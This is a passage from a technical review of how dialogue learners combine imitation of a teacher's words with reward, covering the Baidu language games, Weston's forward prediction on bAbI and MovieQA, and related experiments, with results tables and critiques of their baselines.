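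Zhang and colleagues also ran the older method in the 2018 game. In the published dialogues, that learner begins every reply with "i can see". It repeats most of the names it hears, which avoids a penalty, but it answers questions about unfamiliar fruit with "i can see tiger" or "i can see dog" and never asks what they are. It succeeded in about a third of the word-level tests, while the learner that samples words succeeded in nearly all of them. They attribute the difference to the older method's indirect search through hidden states. That is plausible, but sampling words also lets the reward train the speaking weights, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

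### Remembering a reply and a name

The designs also differ in what the network carries over to the next turn. The 2017 network carries over the state it reached after reading the teacher's sentence. It generates the learner's reply from that state through the controller, but the reply doesn't change the state, so the network can't take the reply into account when it predicts the feedback.

In the 2018 model, the learner's reply is part of the main sequence. The speaker updates the state with each word it produces, and the interpreter starts from the speaker's last state when it predicts the teacher's response. This makes the response easier to predict, because it depends on whether the learner asked about the object. The drawback is that predicting and speaking are less separate, because whenever the reward changes the controller, it also changes the states from which the network predicts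 the teacher's words.

For names that the learner has heard only once, the 2018 version adds an external memory with ten slots. When the teacher says "i observe cherry", the network gives most weight to the word "cherry" and stores its vector together with features of the image. A later picture of a cherry has similar features, so the network can use them to retrieve the word. The probability of each next word is then a mixture:

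$$p(w)=(1-g)\,p_{\mathrm h}(w)+g\,p_{\mathrm r}(w)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm h}$ comes from the recurrent network, $p_{\mathrm r}$ comes from the memory, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 called the fusion gate. In the published examples, $g$ is small for words such as "i", "can" and "see" and large for the names of objects. Suppose the recurrent network has trained only on animals and gives "cherry" a probability of 0.001, while the memory gives it 0.8. With $g=0.9$, the mixture gives it about 0.72, so the learner can say the new name without any change to its weights.

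This formula is part of the shared network, which also uses it to predict the teacher's words. Since the teacher may name the same object several times in a session, imitation alone can teach the network to reuse a name. The dialogues support this. After the teacher says "this is apple", the learner trained only by imitation responds to the next prompt, "tell what there is", with "i can see apple". However, it lacks the habit of asking for a name it doesn't have. The joint learner's memory is not always reliable. In one failed session, the teacher says "it is coconut" and "this is pumpkin", and the learner then answers two questions in a row with "i can see pumpkin".

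### Sharing in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which treat a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The same weights give probabilities for the next token at every position, whoever is speaking. Markers in the text show where each speaker's turn begins. The model continues differently after a user's marker than after its own, so the markers do much of what the controller does.

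A language model can do this because it has seen both parts of a conversation. It has usually read many conversations between other people before anyone trains it to be an assistant, which corresponds to plenty of overheard speech in the pronoun simulations. The learner in the Baidu network had no examples of a learner's speech, so a new marker would have meant nothing at first.

With all the weights shared, developers still have to choose which words each loss covers. They do this with a mask, which marks the positions that count toward the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cross-entropy loss on every assistant turn, and on nothing else, for the version of its model that answers without a chain of thought. This version learns to imitate an expert student, using the user's words as context but not learning to predict them. For the version that reasons before it answers,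 the mask covers only the final answer and the reasoning that led to it.

A joint objective trains on both the model's own tokens and the teacher's. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trains models that type commands into a computer terminal, whose output takes the place of the teacher's reply. It applies a policy gradient to the model's own tokens and a cross-entropy loss to the terminal's output, and computes both losses from the same pass through the model. The cross-entropy loss leaves out the standard warnings about badly formatted commands, because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps.

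Song and colleagues use a prompt to switch the model from its usual role as learner to the role of teacher. To train the model on a critique, they put the task and the model's attempt into a template that asks for feedback, then apply the cross-entropy loss to the teacher's actual critique. After training, the same template lets the model criticise its own attempt and try again without an outside teacher. The Baidu arrangement works the other way round, since the unmodified network produces the teacher's words and the controller makes it produce the learner's.

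Training on more of the conversation could have side effects, because these models have no equivalent of the 2017 gradient stop, which confined the reward to one part of the network. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to play film characters from short biographies. Restricting the loss to the character's own lines reduced copying from the biography and kept the character recognisable. But a loss on all tokens also trains the model to reproduce the biography, so the result is only weak evidence against predicting the partner's lines.

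Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that prediction and action compete for capacity in smaller models. They give this as one possible reason why the 14-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter model on a public benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on their internal tests.

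## Does a learner taught to speak from scratch need both signals?

Both Baidu experiments compare three networks, which learn from the teacher's words, the teacher's reward, or both. All three start with random parameters, so they know no words or grammar. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues concluded that joint learning is "crucial for achieving successful language learning". Reward alone failed completely in both experiments, but how much the reward added to imitation depended heavily on the task.

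### A teacher who gives away the answer

In the 2017 game with four objects, the teacher may ask what is in a given direction, ask where an object is, describe an object, or say nothing. The learner should repeat the teacher's description, or describe an object itself if the teacher says nothing. The teacher accepts only two forms of reply, such as "apple is on the east" or "on the east is apple".

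To find out whether the learner could generalise, Zhang and colleagues held back some questions during training. In one setting, the teacher never asked about certain objects in certain places, such as an avocado to the east. In another, it described some objects, such as the orange, but never asked about them. The tests then included these questions, either mixed with familiar ones or on their own:

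| Test | Reward alone | Imitation alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of object and place, mixed with familiar ones | 0.0% | 83.7% | 98.9% |
| New combinations only | 0.0% | 75.1% | 98.3% |
| Objects never asked about, mixed with familiar ones | 0.0% | 81.6% | 97.5% |
| Objects never asked about, on their own | 0.0% | 70.4% | 89.0% |

Imitation alone does well here because a network that predicts the teacher's feedback already has almost the right reply. The main obstacle is that half the feedback starts with "yes" or "no", and a reply with that prefix is wrong. If the network sampled its replies from an accurate prediction, it would include the prefix half the time and could not score much above 50 per cent. It probably output the single most likely sentence instead, which would usually have no prefix.

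The reward removed most of the remaining mistakes. In the mixed test of new combinations, the error rate fell from 16.3 per cent with imitation alone to 1.1 per cent with joint training. For objects that the teacher had only described, the joint learner's error rate was 2.5 per cent in the mixed test but 11.0 per cent when the test contained nothing else. Zhang and colleagues write that the joint learner behaves consistently in the harder tests, which is true for new combinations but not for these objects.

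### When the learner has to ask

The 2018 game is much harder for a pure imitator, because the right reply is often a question. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on pictures of 40 kinds of animal and tested them on 16 kinds of fruit and vegetable, without any further training. The learner had to use a name after hearing it once. A session was a success only if the learner asked about every object it didn't know and correctly named each one it had learned about, both in answer to questions and when the teacher said nothing.

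In the simplest version, teacher and learner exchange single words. The table gives the results of 1,000 test sessions. It also shows what each learner says in the dialogues that Zhang and colleagues published from a later version with whole sentences. The older joint method, from 2017, varies the network's state before it starts to speak rather than the words themselves.

| Training | Successful sessions | Average total reward | What the learner says |
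|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.0% | −6.0 | nothing |
| Imitation alone | 28.6% | −2.7 | questions and names, often at the wrong moment |
| Older joint method | 32.1% | −1.2 | "i can see" and a name, whether or not it knows the object |
| New joint method | 97.4% | +1.1 | a question about a new object, and its name later on |

A learner that makes no mistakes usually earns between 1.0 and 1.2 per session, depending on how many objects it has to ask about before answering. The new method's average of 1.1 is therefore close to the maximum.

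### Why reward alone leads to silence

The learner trained on reward alone has to produce a good reply by chance before the reward can reinforce it. In the single-word game, it must produce the right word and then a marker that ends the sentence. If it chose each at random from 80 equally likely options, including the marker, it would say exactly "what" about once in 6,400 replies, or less than once in 1,000 full sessions. The question would earn a reward only if the teacher had not just named the object.

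The odds in the 2017 game are far worse, since a correct reply has five words. A network that chose at random among only 20 words and always stopped after the fifth would give one of the two accepted answers about once in 1.6 million attempts. Until it did, it would earn −1 for every reply and learn nothing from the reward.

One success in 6,400 replies might still be enough to learn from over a long training run. But a single chance success changes the policy only slightly, and the next one may be another thousand sessions away. Silence is easier to produce because it requires only the end marker. It receives the same −1 as a string of nonsense, so the reward doesn't push the network toward silence or away from it.

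### Why imitation alone asks at the wrong time

A learner that only imitates has no trouble forming sentences. According to Zhang and colleagues, it earns more reward than the reward-only learner partly because it produces sensible sentences, such as questions, that avoid some penalties. But a question earns a small reward when the object is new and a penalty when the teacher has just named it.

The teacher asks questions no more often about objects that the learner doesn't know, so its words don't show the learner when to ask. Training on more of the teacher's speech would therefore make the imitator better at predicting the teacher, but not at deciding when to ask.

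The joint learner also learns when to answer. In one published session, the teacher says "i see blueberry" and the learner repeats "blueberry". When the teacher later says "tell what it is", the learner answers "this is blueberry".

### Joint training was not enough by itself

The older joint method also used both signals, yet it succeeded in only 32.1 per cent of sessions. With 1,000 sessions per method, its lead of 3.5 percentage points over imitation could be due to chance, but its average reward was clearly higher. If a successful session received a reward of about 1.1, the imitator's failed sessions averaged about −4.2 and the older joint learner's about −2.3. Training on the reward had therefore removed many individual mistakes without producing many more fully correct sessions.

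The older joint learner never asks a question in the published dialogues, and a reward for asking can't help a learner that never asks. The new method samples its replies word by word, so it tries questions during training. This suggests that a joint objective works only if the policy also explores the right kinds of reply, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

The new joint learner was less reliable when the teacher used sentences of up to five words. It succeeded in 82.8 per cent of sessions and earned an average of 0.8, again more than the other methods. Harder pictures, as well as longer sentences, may have contributed to the drop from 97.4 per cent in the single-word test. In that test, the learner saw the same picture of an object throughout a session. In the sentence test, a session had a 50 per cent chance of including a different picture, say of another cherry. Zhang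 and colleagues found in separate single-word tests that such changes lower the success rate, especially for networks that trained without them. They don't report the sentence test without varied pictures, so the effect of the longer sentences alone is unknown.

### What the Baidu comparisons leave open

The teacher in both experiments is a script that never misunderstands the learner or misjudges a reply by its own rules. But under the exact-match rule of 2017, a learner with a better command of English could score lower. In the 2018 game, 56 of the 80 vocabulary entries are names of animals, fruit and vegetables, and the teacher's grammar uses only 12 other words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial game has much less variety than real conversation and that extending the method to natural language may not be easy.

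The choice of baselines is a more serious problem. A network that starts from nothing and learns only from reward is a weak baseline. Other researchers were already using rewards to improve networks that had first learned language from text, and both Baidu papers cite such work. Yet neither paper tests a learner trained in its game on imitation first and reward afterwards. Such a learner would already know the teacher's questions and statements when the rewards began, so it would not have to discover them by combining random words.

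The missing baseline is a realistic alternative. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for papers for a workshop on training language models with limited text, describes an example system that learns first from text and then from simulated caregiver feedback. The Baidu results show that the learner needs something to imitate before the reward can help much, but not that it has to receive both signals at the same time.

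### A test with ordinary English

In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) ran an independent test with a larger network and ordinary English. Their learner has the architecture of GPT-2, an early transformer language model from OpenAI, but starts with random parameters. In three of every four training steps, it learns to predict corpus text, using a cross-entropy loss. In the fourth, it gets the first five tokens of a sentence and writes a continuation, called a trial. A teacher with the same architecture, already trained for 100,000 steps, provides a demonstration by continuing the same sentence.

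A separate model then scores both continuations. Ma and colleagues trained it on more than 2.5 million continuations, taken from over 100 stages of the teacher's own training, to estimate the stage at which text of a given quality normally appears. If the learner is at step $n$ and the text looks typical of step $\hat n$, the reward is

$$r=\log(\hat n/n).$$

Text typical of step 5,000 therefore earns $\log 10$ if the learner produces it at step 500, and $-\log 10$ if the learner still produces it at step 50,000. The learner has to keep improving to earn a positive reward.

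This differs from the Baidu method in two ways. First, the teacher would continue the sentence in the same way whatever the learner wrote. Second, the learner is trained on the demonstration with a policy gradient method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), rather than through a separate cross-entropy loss. PPO treats the demonstration as if the learner had produced it, and makes it more or less likely according to its advantage.

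Ma and colleagues then removed the trials, the demonstrations or both. They used surprisal to measure how soon the learner acquired a word. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the word where it occurs. The table shows roughly how many training steps passed before surprisal fell halfway from its highest to its lowest level, based on five runs for each method. The BabyLM corpus contains a lot of transcribed speech, while BookCorpus consists of books. The children's words come from a standard inventory of early vocabulary.

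| Training | BabyLM, common words | BabyLM, children's words | BookCorpus, common words | BookCorpus, children's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus text only | 870 | 850 | 790 | 1,000 |
| With trials | 790 | 720 | 930 | 1,120 |
| With demonstrations | 400 | 300 | 320 | 460 |
| With both | 130 | 130 | 130 | 290 |

Trials alone made learning slightly faster on one corpus and slightly slower on the other. Demonstrations cut the number of steps by more than half, and adding trials cut it much further. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difference in reward between demonstrations and trials. Early in training, the learner's own attempts are all poor, so their rewards do little to show it which ones are better. A good continuation from the teacher gives the learner something better to move towards.

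The demonstrations also affect which words the learner acquires. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues prevented the teacher from using 40 chosen words from each test vocabulary, replacing each with the next most likely word. The learner took longer to acquire those words but eventually picked them up from the corpus and its own trials. Ma and colleagues also found that function words and predicates became more predictable as the learner used them more often, which they describe as practice making perfect. Causation could also run the other way, since a network produces more of the words it has already learned.

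### Faster learning, but not better learning

The advantage of the combined method was temporary. By the end of training, its vocabulary was about as large as that of the network trained only on corpus text. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, the two BabyLM networks averaged 67.5 and 67.2. The combined method wasn't always faster during training either. For children's words in BookCorpus, demonstrations alone took about 930 steps, against 1,290 for the combined method, averaged over several stages of learning from halfway to 95 per cent of the total fall in surprisal.

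The combined method needed more computing overall, despite taking fewer steps. Each run took 36 hours on two graphics processors for 10,000 steps, while training the teacher took 20 hours on four of the same processors for 100,000 steps. Each step of the combined method therefore used about nine times as much computing, which more than cancels out a sevenfold reduction in steps. The method also needs a trained teacher and a trained reward model before the learner can begin.

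Ma and colleagues checked whether the learner benefited only from the extra text. They replaced the policy gradient with ordinary cross-entropy training on both the trials and the demonstrations, and the network learned at almost the same rate as with corpus text alone. This suggests that the reward matters, but the comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage because it trains the network to copy its own poor attempts as faithfully as the teacher's good ones. Ma and colleagues also say the setting is not fair. Cross-entropy training on the demonstrations alone would have been a better test of what the reward adds.

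The form of the reward may explain part of the early gain. If a demonstration looks typical of step 100,000, its reward (using natural logarithms) is about 6.9 when the learner is at step 100, but only 2.3 at step 10,000. Demonstrations can therefore influence the learner especially strongly at the beginning, which is also when it gains most from them.

All of these networks spent three quarters of their steps predicting corpus text, so none of them learned from reward alone. The experiment shows what trials and demonstrations add for a learner that is already imitating, so it can't confirm the complete failure that Zhang and colleagues observed. It does support their view that a learner's own attempts help little early on without good language to imitate.

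A later experiment with small language models suggests the same. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) reports that a model's conversations were more coherent when a teacher gave it continuing feedback as well as demonstrations. Fixed demonstrations alone brought only limited gains. But the two experiments also used different kinds of demonstration, so the feedback may not explain all of the difference.

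Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021), in *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning in Children's Early Acquisition*, trained a network to describe pictures. Alternating between imitation and reward from the start prevented the network from learning, but reward helped after a period of imitation. Ma and colleagues suspect that the reward explains why these results differ from their own. Nikolaus and Fourtassi scored each description by how many words and phrases it shared with human-written descriptions, but the network never received a demonstration in response to its attempts. The reward-only part of their training therefore resembles the trials that brought Ma's learner little benefit, although those trials did not stop it from learning.

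## Can predicting the teacher's reaction teach the right answer?

Exploration is much easier for the learner in Weston's *Dialog-based Language Learning* than for the Baidu learner, because it picks an answer from a list instead of composing a sentence. The difficulty is interpreting the teacher's reply, since an untrained network can't tell whether it is positive or negative. Forward prediction trains the learner to predict that reply, and the learner often learns to answer correctly as a by-product, without using any reward.

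### From the question to the teacher's reply

The learner is a memory network, which stores sentences as separate entries and looks up the ones that match a question. Suppose the story says that Mary goes to the hallway, John goes to the bathroom, and Mary then goes to the kitchen, and the teacher asks "Where is Mary?". A matrix $A$ turns every word into a vector, and a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. The network compares the question with each stored sentence, gives better matches more weight, and adds the weighted average of the sentence vectors to the question's vector. It does this twice, applying a learned matrix each time. The result is a vector $u$ that should contain the information in the story relevant to the question.

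The network then compares $u$ with each candidate answer $y_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\big(u^\top A y_i\big)$$

An ordinary question-answering network stops here and gives the answer with the highest $p_i$. Forward prediction adds more layers on top. Suppose the answer in the training data was "bedroom" and the teacher replied "No, that's incorrect". The network mixes all the candidate answers in proportion to their probabilities and marks the answer $a$ that was actually given by adding a learned vector $\beta$ to it:

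$$o=\sum_i p_i\big(A y_i+\beta\,[a=y_i]\big)=\sum_i p_i\,A y_i+p_a\,\beta$$

The bracket is 1 for the answer given and 0 for all the others. The right-hand side separates the mixture into an average of the answers to which the network gives high probability and the marker $\beta$, whose weight is the probability that the network gave to the answer in the data.

Another learned matrix combines $o$ with $u$, and the network compares the result with a list of the teacher's possible replies. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the reply the teacher gave. When the list is long, the network compares that reply with only a sample of the others.

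The part of the network that computes $p$ takes the story and the question as input, but not the answer given, which enters only through the marker. After training, Weston removes the added layers and uses $p$ to answer questions, although $p$ was never trained with right answers as targets. Later work applies the same idea to language models. For example, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to predict a user's reply to its draft. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Weston co-wrote, also uses the idea.

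### Why the prediction depends on the answer

Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" a probability of 0.02. The marker then enters the mixture with a weight of 0.9 if the answer in the data is "kitchen", or 0.02 if it is "bedroom". The upper layers can learn to predict "Yes, that's right!" when the marker is strong and "No, that's incorrect" when it is weak.

A network that can't find Mary in the story might give each of six places a probability of 1/6. The marker then has the same weight whichever place the answer names, so the network can only predict how often the teacher approves overall. To predict the teacher's reaction to a particular answer, it has to work out where Mary is.

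We can calculate the possible gain for a teacher who only says whether the answer was right. Weston's teacher has six ways to approve and six ways to disapprove. If half the answers are right and the teacher picks among the phrases at random, the network that can't find Mary gives each of the 12 phrases a probability of 1/12, for a loss of 2.48. A network that always knows the answer still can't predict which of six phrases the teacher will use, so its loss is 1.79. The difference of 0.69 is the most the network can gain from knowing the answer. It shrinks to 0.33 when 10 per cent of the answers are right, and to 0.06 when 1 per cent are, because a network that always expects disapproval is then rarely wrong.

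This explains why the network has to separate right answers from wrong ones, but not why it should prefer the right ones. Larochelle, a machine learning researcher who summarized the paper soon after it appeared, admitted to not yet understanding why forward prediction works or what the marker contributes. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in general terms. For any teacher whose replies depend on whether the answer was right, there could be another who approves of exactly the opposite answers and produces the same replies. Without further information, no learner can tell which teacher it has.

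The missing information can be as simple as the fact that most random answers are wrong. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* that a learner can then succeed from replies alone, if the replies depend only on whether the answer was right. Their method searches for a way of answering and a way of interpreting the replies that together appear to beat random answering by as much as possible. With six places, a learner that always answers correctly and interprets the replies correctly scores 5/6 above random answering, while one that always answers wrongly and interprets the replies backwards scores only 1/6 above. With two places, both score 1/2 above, so the method can't distinguish them.

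Forward prediction seems to benefit from the same asymmetry, though Weston doesn't put it that way. The network could give the right place a probability of 0 and each of the other five a probability of 0.2. The marker would then be absent after right answers and present after wrong ones, so the network could still predict the teacher's reaction. But the marker would differ by only 0.2 between right and wrong answers, instead of 1, so training should find the proper solution more easily. With only two candidates, the backwards solution would be just as good. Some information about the right answers may also have entered through settings such as the learning rate, because Weston tuned these on separate validation questions, presumably by accuracy.

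A correction such as "No, the answer is kitchen" avoids the problem because it contains the answer. The possible corrections differ only in the place they name. The first part of the mixture, $\sum_i p_i A y_i$, is close to the vector for "kitchen" when the network gives "kitchen" a high probability, and the vector for the correction includes the same word. Learning to predict the correction therefore directly raises the probability of "kitchen". Wrong answers also become more useful than right ones, since only they draw a correction.

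### How the reward joins in

Reward-based imitation (RBI) trains only on rewarded answers and uses the network without the added layers. Each gradient step raises the probability $p_a$ of one rewarded answer.

The combined method trains both versions of the network with shared weights, taking a separate gradient step for each loss that applies to an answer. If the network answers "kitchen" and is rewarded, the method takes an RBI step, which makes "kitchen" more probable for this story and question, and a forward prediction step on the teacher's reply, "Yes, that's right!". If the network answers "bedroom" and isn't rewarded, the method takes only the forward prediction step. With small steps, this is nearly the same as minimising the plain sum of the two losses.

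Besides general knowledge of the stories, RBI and forward prediction share a set of probabilities, which RBI adjusts and forward prediction uses to weight the marker. A single rewarded answer of "kitchen" therefore helps to settle which of the two mirror-image solutions is right, and forward prediction can then also learn from all the answers that earned no reward. In the Baidu model, by contrast, a controller stands between predicting the teacher's reaction and answering.

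### Ten kinds of teaching

Weston tested these methods on two sets of questions. The bAbI stories, such as the one about Mary, provide 1,000 training questions for each kind of teaching. MovieQA provides about 96,000 questions about films and a database of about 85,000 facts. The table lists the ten kinds of teaching, with examples for the question "Where is John?" when the right answer is "bathroom".

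| Kind of teaching | What follows a wrong answer | Reward for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert student | nothing, because the expert is always right | not needed |
| Yes or no | "No, that's incorrect" | always |
| Answers supplied | "No, the answer is bathroom" | always |
| Hints | "No, they are upstairs" | always |
| Supporting facts | "No, because John moved to the bathroom" | always |
| Partial rewards | the same as for answers supplied | half of the time |
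| No rewards | the same as for answers supplied | never |
| Mixture | expert answers half of the time, otherwise yes or no | always, outside the expert's half |
| Asking for corrections | the answer, after a request for help | always |
| Asking for facts | a relevant fact, after a request for help | always |

Apart from the expert's answers, the answers come from a script that is right 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues, who later let the learner give its own answers, describe the script as omniscient but deliberately imperfect, since it has to know the right answer to give it at a chosen rate. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference to which Weston submitted the paper, objected that the learner only observes another student's conversation with the teacher. The requests for help are also scripted, so the learner never has to learn when to ask.

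The lowest rate, 1 per cent, is probably misleading for bAbI. According to the instructions for Weston's published code, the setting controls how often the script gives the correct answer rather than a random one, and a random answer can be right by luck. With six places to choose from, a script set to 1 per cent would be right about 17.5 per cent of the time, giving RBI about 175 usable answers out of 1,000 rather than ten. The higher number fits RBI's results better, since it reached 91 per cent accuracy with yes-or-no feedback at this setting, which it could hardly have learned from ten examples. Lucky guesses should be much rarer in MovieQA, where the script's published mistakes include film titles and names from across the database.

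### What each method learned

Weston counts a bAbI task as passed at 95 per cent accuracy. The three numbers in each table cell are for scripts that are right 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the time. Plain imitation copies every answer, right or wrong.

| Training | bAbI tasks passed, out of ten | MovieQA, mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1 / 1 / 1 | 52 / 36 / 34 |
| RBI | 9 / 5 / 2 | 52 / 38 / 34 |
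| Forward prediction | 5 / 5 / 4 | 52 / 45 / 40 |
| RBI and forward prediction | 10 / 8 / 8 | 69 / 60 / 50 |

RBI depends heavily on how often the script is right. Forward prediction is steadier, but it can't learn from the expert student, because the teacher doesn't reply to the expert. It also did badly on bAbI when the answer or fact came only after a request for help, with accuracies between 15 and 48 per cent. Weston attributes this to the question no longer coming just before the feedback.

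The combination helped most when the teacher said only yes or no about films. With a script that was right half the time, RBI reached 52 per cent, forward prediction 48 per cent and the combination 68 per cent. RBI alone used only the half of the answers that were right, while forward prediction alone used all of them but had no signal showing which were good.

The result that attracted the most attention was that forward prediction can learn without any reward. On the bAbI task with no reward, it reached 100, 98 and 99 per cent, while RBI had no examples to learn from and scored between 20 and 29 per cent. On MovieQA, forward prediction reached 60, 53 and 58 per cent, and RBI 21 or 22. The teacher in this task still gives the right answer after every mistake, so the learner doesn't have to find out what "yes" and "no" mean. Only the reward is missing, although Weston calls the task "no feedback".

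The yes-or-no task is a harder test of learning without reward. Its teacher gives rewards, but forward prediction ignores them. As the script got worse, forward prediction's accuracy fell from 93 per cent to 54 and then 30 on bAbI, and from 48 per cent to 34 and then 24 on MovieQA. Networks with nothing to learn from score about 21 to 24 per cent on MovieQA, so forward prediction learned almost nothing from a teacher who nearly always said no. The calculation above predicts this, because such a teacher's words hardly depend on what the network knows.

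A NIPS reviewer argued that words like "right" and "correct" are a kind of reward signal, and that real conversation partners don't always use them. The first point is fair, though the learner still has to discover which words signal a correct answer. The second matters more for using the method outside a test, because a reply such as "Interesting, and where is John?" would tell the learner much less about whether its answer was right.

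Bias in the script's answers also matters. On yes-or-no bAbI, Weston changed the script that was right half the time, so that half of its remaining answers were "bathroom" and the other half were random. Forward prediction's accuracy fell from 93 to 68 per cent. With six places, and counting lucky guesses, about a third of the "bathroom" answers would be right, against roughly 70 per cent of the others. The network could therefore predict much of the teacher's reaction from the answer alone, without reading the story. The version of the paper that Larochelle summarised gave 80 per cent for this test, with a script that was right 10 per cent of the time. The size of the effect is uncertain because that result is higher than the 54 per cent for the unbiased script, which puzzled Larochelle.

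### What more informative replies are worth

With a script that answered correctly 1 per cent of the time, forward prediction on MovieQA reached 24 per cent accuracy from yes-or-no replies, 33 from supporting facts, 42 from hints and 58 from answers. The hint "No, it is a director" narrows the choice of answers to "Who directed Monsters, Inc.?", even though the question already implies it. The network chooses among words in the database facts it has retrieved, such as a film's actors, genre and year, and few of those words will name directors.

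In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) derive how much such differences can matter when a learner has to find a hidden solution of $L$ steps with $S$ options at each step. Their measure of difficulty grows like $S^L$ if the teacher says only whether the whole solution is right, like $S\cdot L$ if the teacher points out the first wrong step, and like $L$ if the teacher corrects that step. It stays constant if the teacher gives the full solution. With ten options and five steps, these come to 100,000, 50, 5 and 1, ignoring constant factors.

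Weston's questions need a single answer, so the differences should be far smaller. The theory also assumes a learner that can already interpret the feedback. Forward prediction starts without that ability, which may be partly why answers supplied in feedback helped less than an expert's answers. On MovieQA, the combination reached 69, 65 and 62 per cent with answers supplied, while plain imitation of the expert reached 80. A NIPS reviewer raised this gap and suggested that the answer is less explicit inside "No, the answer is kitchen" than on its own. The reviewer also wanted a stronger baseline that trained on the answers in such replies, because RBI discards them. Weston didn't include one, so the experiments don't show whether predicting a correction works better than learning the answer it contains.

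### When almost no answer earns a reward

The combination has the best average on MovieQA at every setting, but the averages include the expert and mixture tasks, in which forward prediction alone can't use the expert's answers. Without those two tasks, the combination leads forward prediction by about 12 percentage points when the script is right half the time and 6 when it is right 10 per cent of the time. When the script is right 1 per cent of the time, both average 44 per cent.

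The results for individual tasks at 1 per cent vary widely around that average:

| Kind of teaching, MovieQA | RBI (%) | Forward prediction (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert student | 80 | 24 | 77 |
| Yes or no | 26 | 24 | 34 |
| Answers supplied | 27 | 58 | 62 |
| Hints | 28 | 42 | 32 |
| Supporting facts | 26 | 33 | 40 |
| Partial rewards | 24 | 58 | 62 |
| No rewards | 21 | 58 | 50 |
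| Mixture | 51 | 23 | 69 |
| Asking for corrections | 26 | 44 | 39 |
| Asking for facts | 27 | 35 | 36 |

Forward prediction alone beats the combination in three tasks: hints (42 against 32), no rewards (58 against 50) and asking for corrections (44 against 39). One possible explanation is that training on a very rare reward makes the model worse. About 960 of the 96,000 answers are right, and repeated RBI steps on so few examples might bias the shared weights towards those particular answers.

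The task without rewards makes this explanation doubtful. RBI has nothing to train on there, so the combined method should be the same as forward prediction. Yet it scored 8 points lower, and 1 and 3 points higher at the other two settings. With about 10,000 test questions, the random choice of questions explains less than a point of such a gap. The rest must come from training, perhaps from different random starting weights or training settings. If these differences can produce a gap of 8 points where the reward plays no part, gaps of 10 and 5 points in the other two tasks are weak evidence of harm.

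Weston reports a single accuracy for each combination of method, task and script, with no estimate of error. A NIPS reviewer criticised this and pointed out that accuracy on bAbI ranged from 20 to 29 per cent even among networks that should have been guessing.

The three tasks with supplied answers differ only in how often a right answer earns a reward. Forward prediction, which ignores rewards, scored 58 per cent in all three. The combination scored 62 per cent when every right answer earned a reward, 62 when half did and 50 when none did. About 480 rewards among 96,000 answers evidently didn't hurt and may have helped a little.

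The results for Hints on bAbI point the same way. At the 1 per cent setting, forward prediction reached 66 per cent and the combination reached 100 per cent, the reverse of the result on MovieQA. But if lucky guesses are as common in bAbI as the code suggests, rewards there were far from rare. So when almost no answers earn a reward, adding the reward seems to help little on average, and its effect on any one task is too uncertain to call. On MovieQA, the reward clearly helps once about one answer in ten earns it.

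With the expert student, the teacher gave no reply for forward prediction to learn from. Plain imitation and RBI both reached 80 per cent on MovieQA, while RBI combined with forward prediction reached 77. Even without a reply, the forward prediction steps may have changed the weights shared with RBI. On bAbI, imitation and RBI reached 100 per cent and the combination 99 or 100, so adding forward prediction did little harm.

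## Does the method work when people are the teachers?

Weston's learner trains on conversations that a script has already had with the teacher, so what it learns can't affect the teacher's replies. A learner that talks with people gets reactions to its own answers. Li and colleagues, including Weston, studied learning from such reactions, first with a scripted teacher and then with replies that people had written.

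The learner is again a memory network, and the questions come from the bAbI stories and a film database. In the bAbI experiment, the learner starts with random parameters and answers a full set of training questions. It then trains on the teacher's reactions until it stops improving, and repeats the cycle with another set. The teacher corrects every wrong answer ("No, the answer is kitchen") and rewards half of the right ones.

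### Running out of corrections

Forward prediction (FP), which trains the learner to predict the teacher's reaction, worked very well for three rounds and then collapsed. The table gives the accuracy on test questions after each round, in per cent:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBI | 74 | 87 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| FP | 99 | 96 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 29 |
| FP, a quarter of answers random | 96 | 88 | 94 | 26 | 64 | 99 |
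| FP, half of answers random | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| FP, balanced replies | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| RBI and FP | 99 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 |

Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the learner's earlier success. After the third round it answered almost everything correctly, so in the fourth it received almost nothing but approval. A network can predict approval without using the story, and this one came to predict the same replies whatever the input, so its accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Most of its answers were now wrong, so the teacher corrected them. The learner recovered in the fifth round, after which it again received almost no corrections.

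A shortage of corrections is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one. Li and colleagues also ran a version in which the teacher rewards every right answer. Forward prediction ignores rewards, so for this method the second version repeats the first. Accuracy over successive rounds was 100, 19, 86, 30, 99 and 22 per cent. The learner that was right 86 per cent of the time still received plenty of corrections, yet its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in the next round. In the first version, a learner with 96 per cent accuracy received far fewer corrections and then reached 100 per cent. Chance differences between training runs probably matter too.

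### Three remedies

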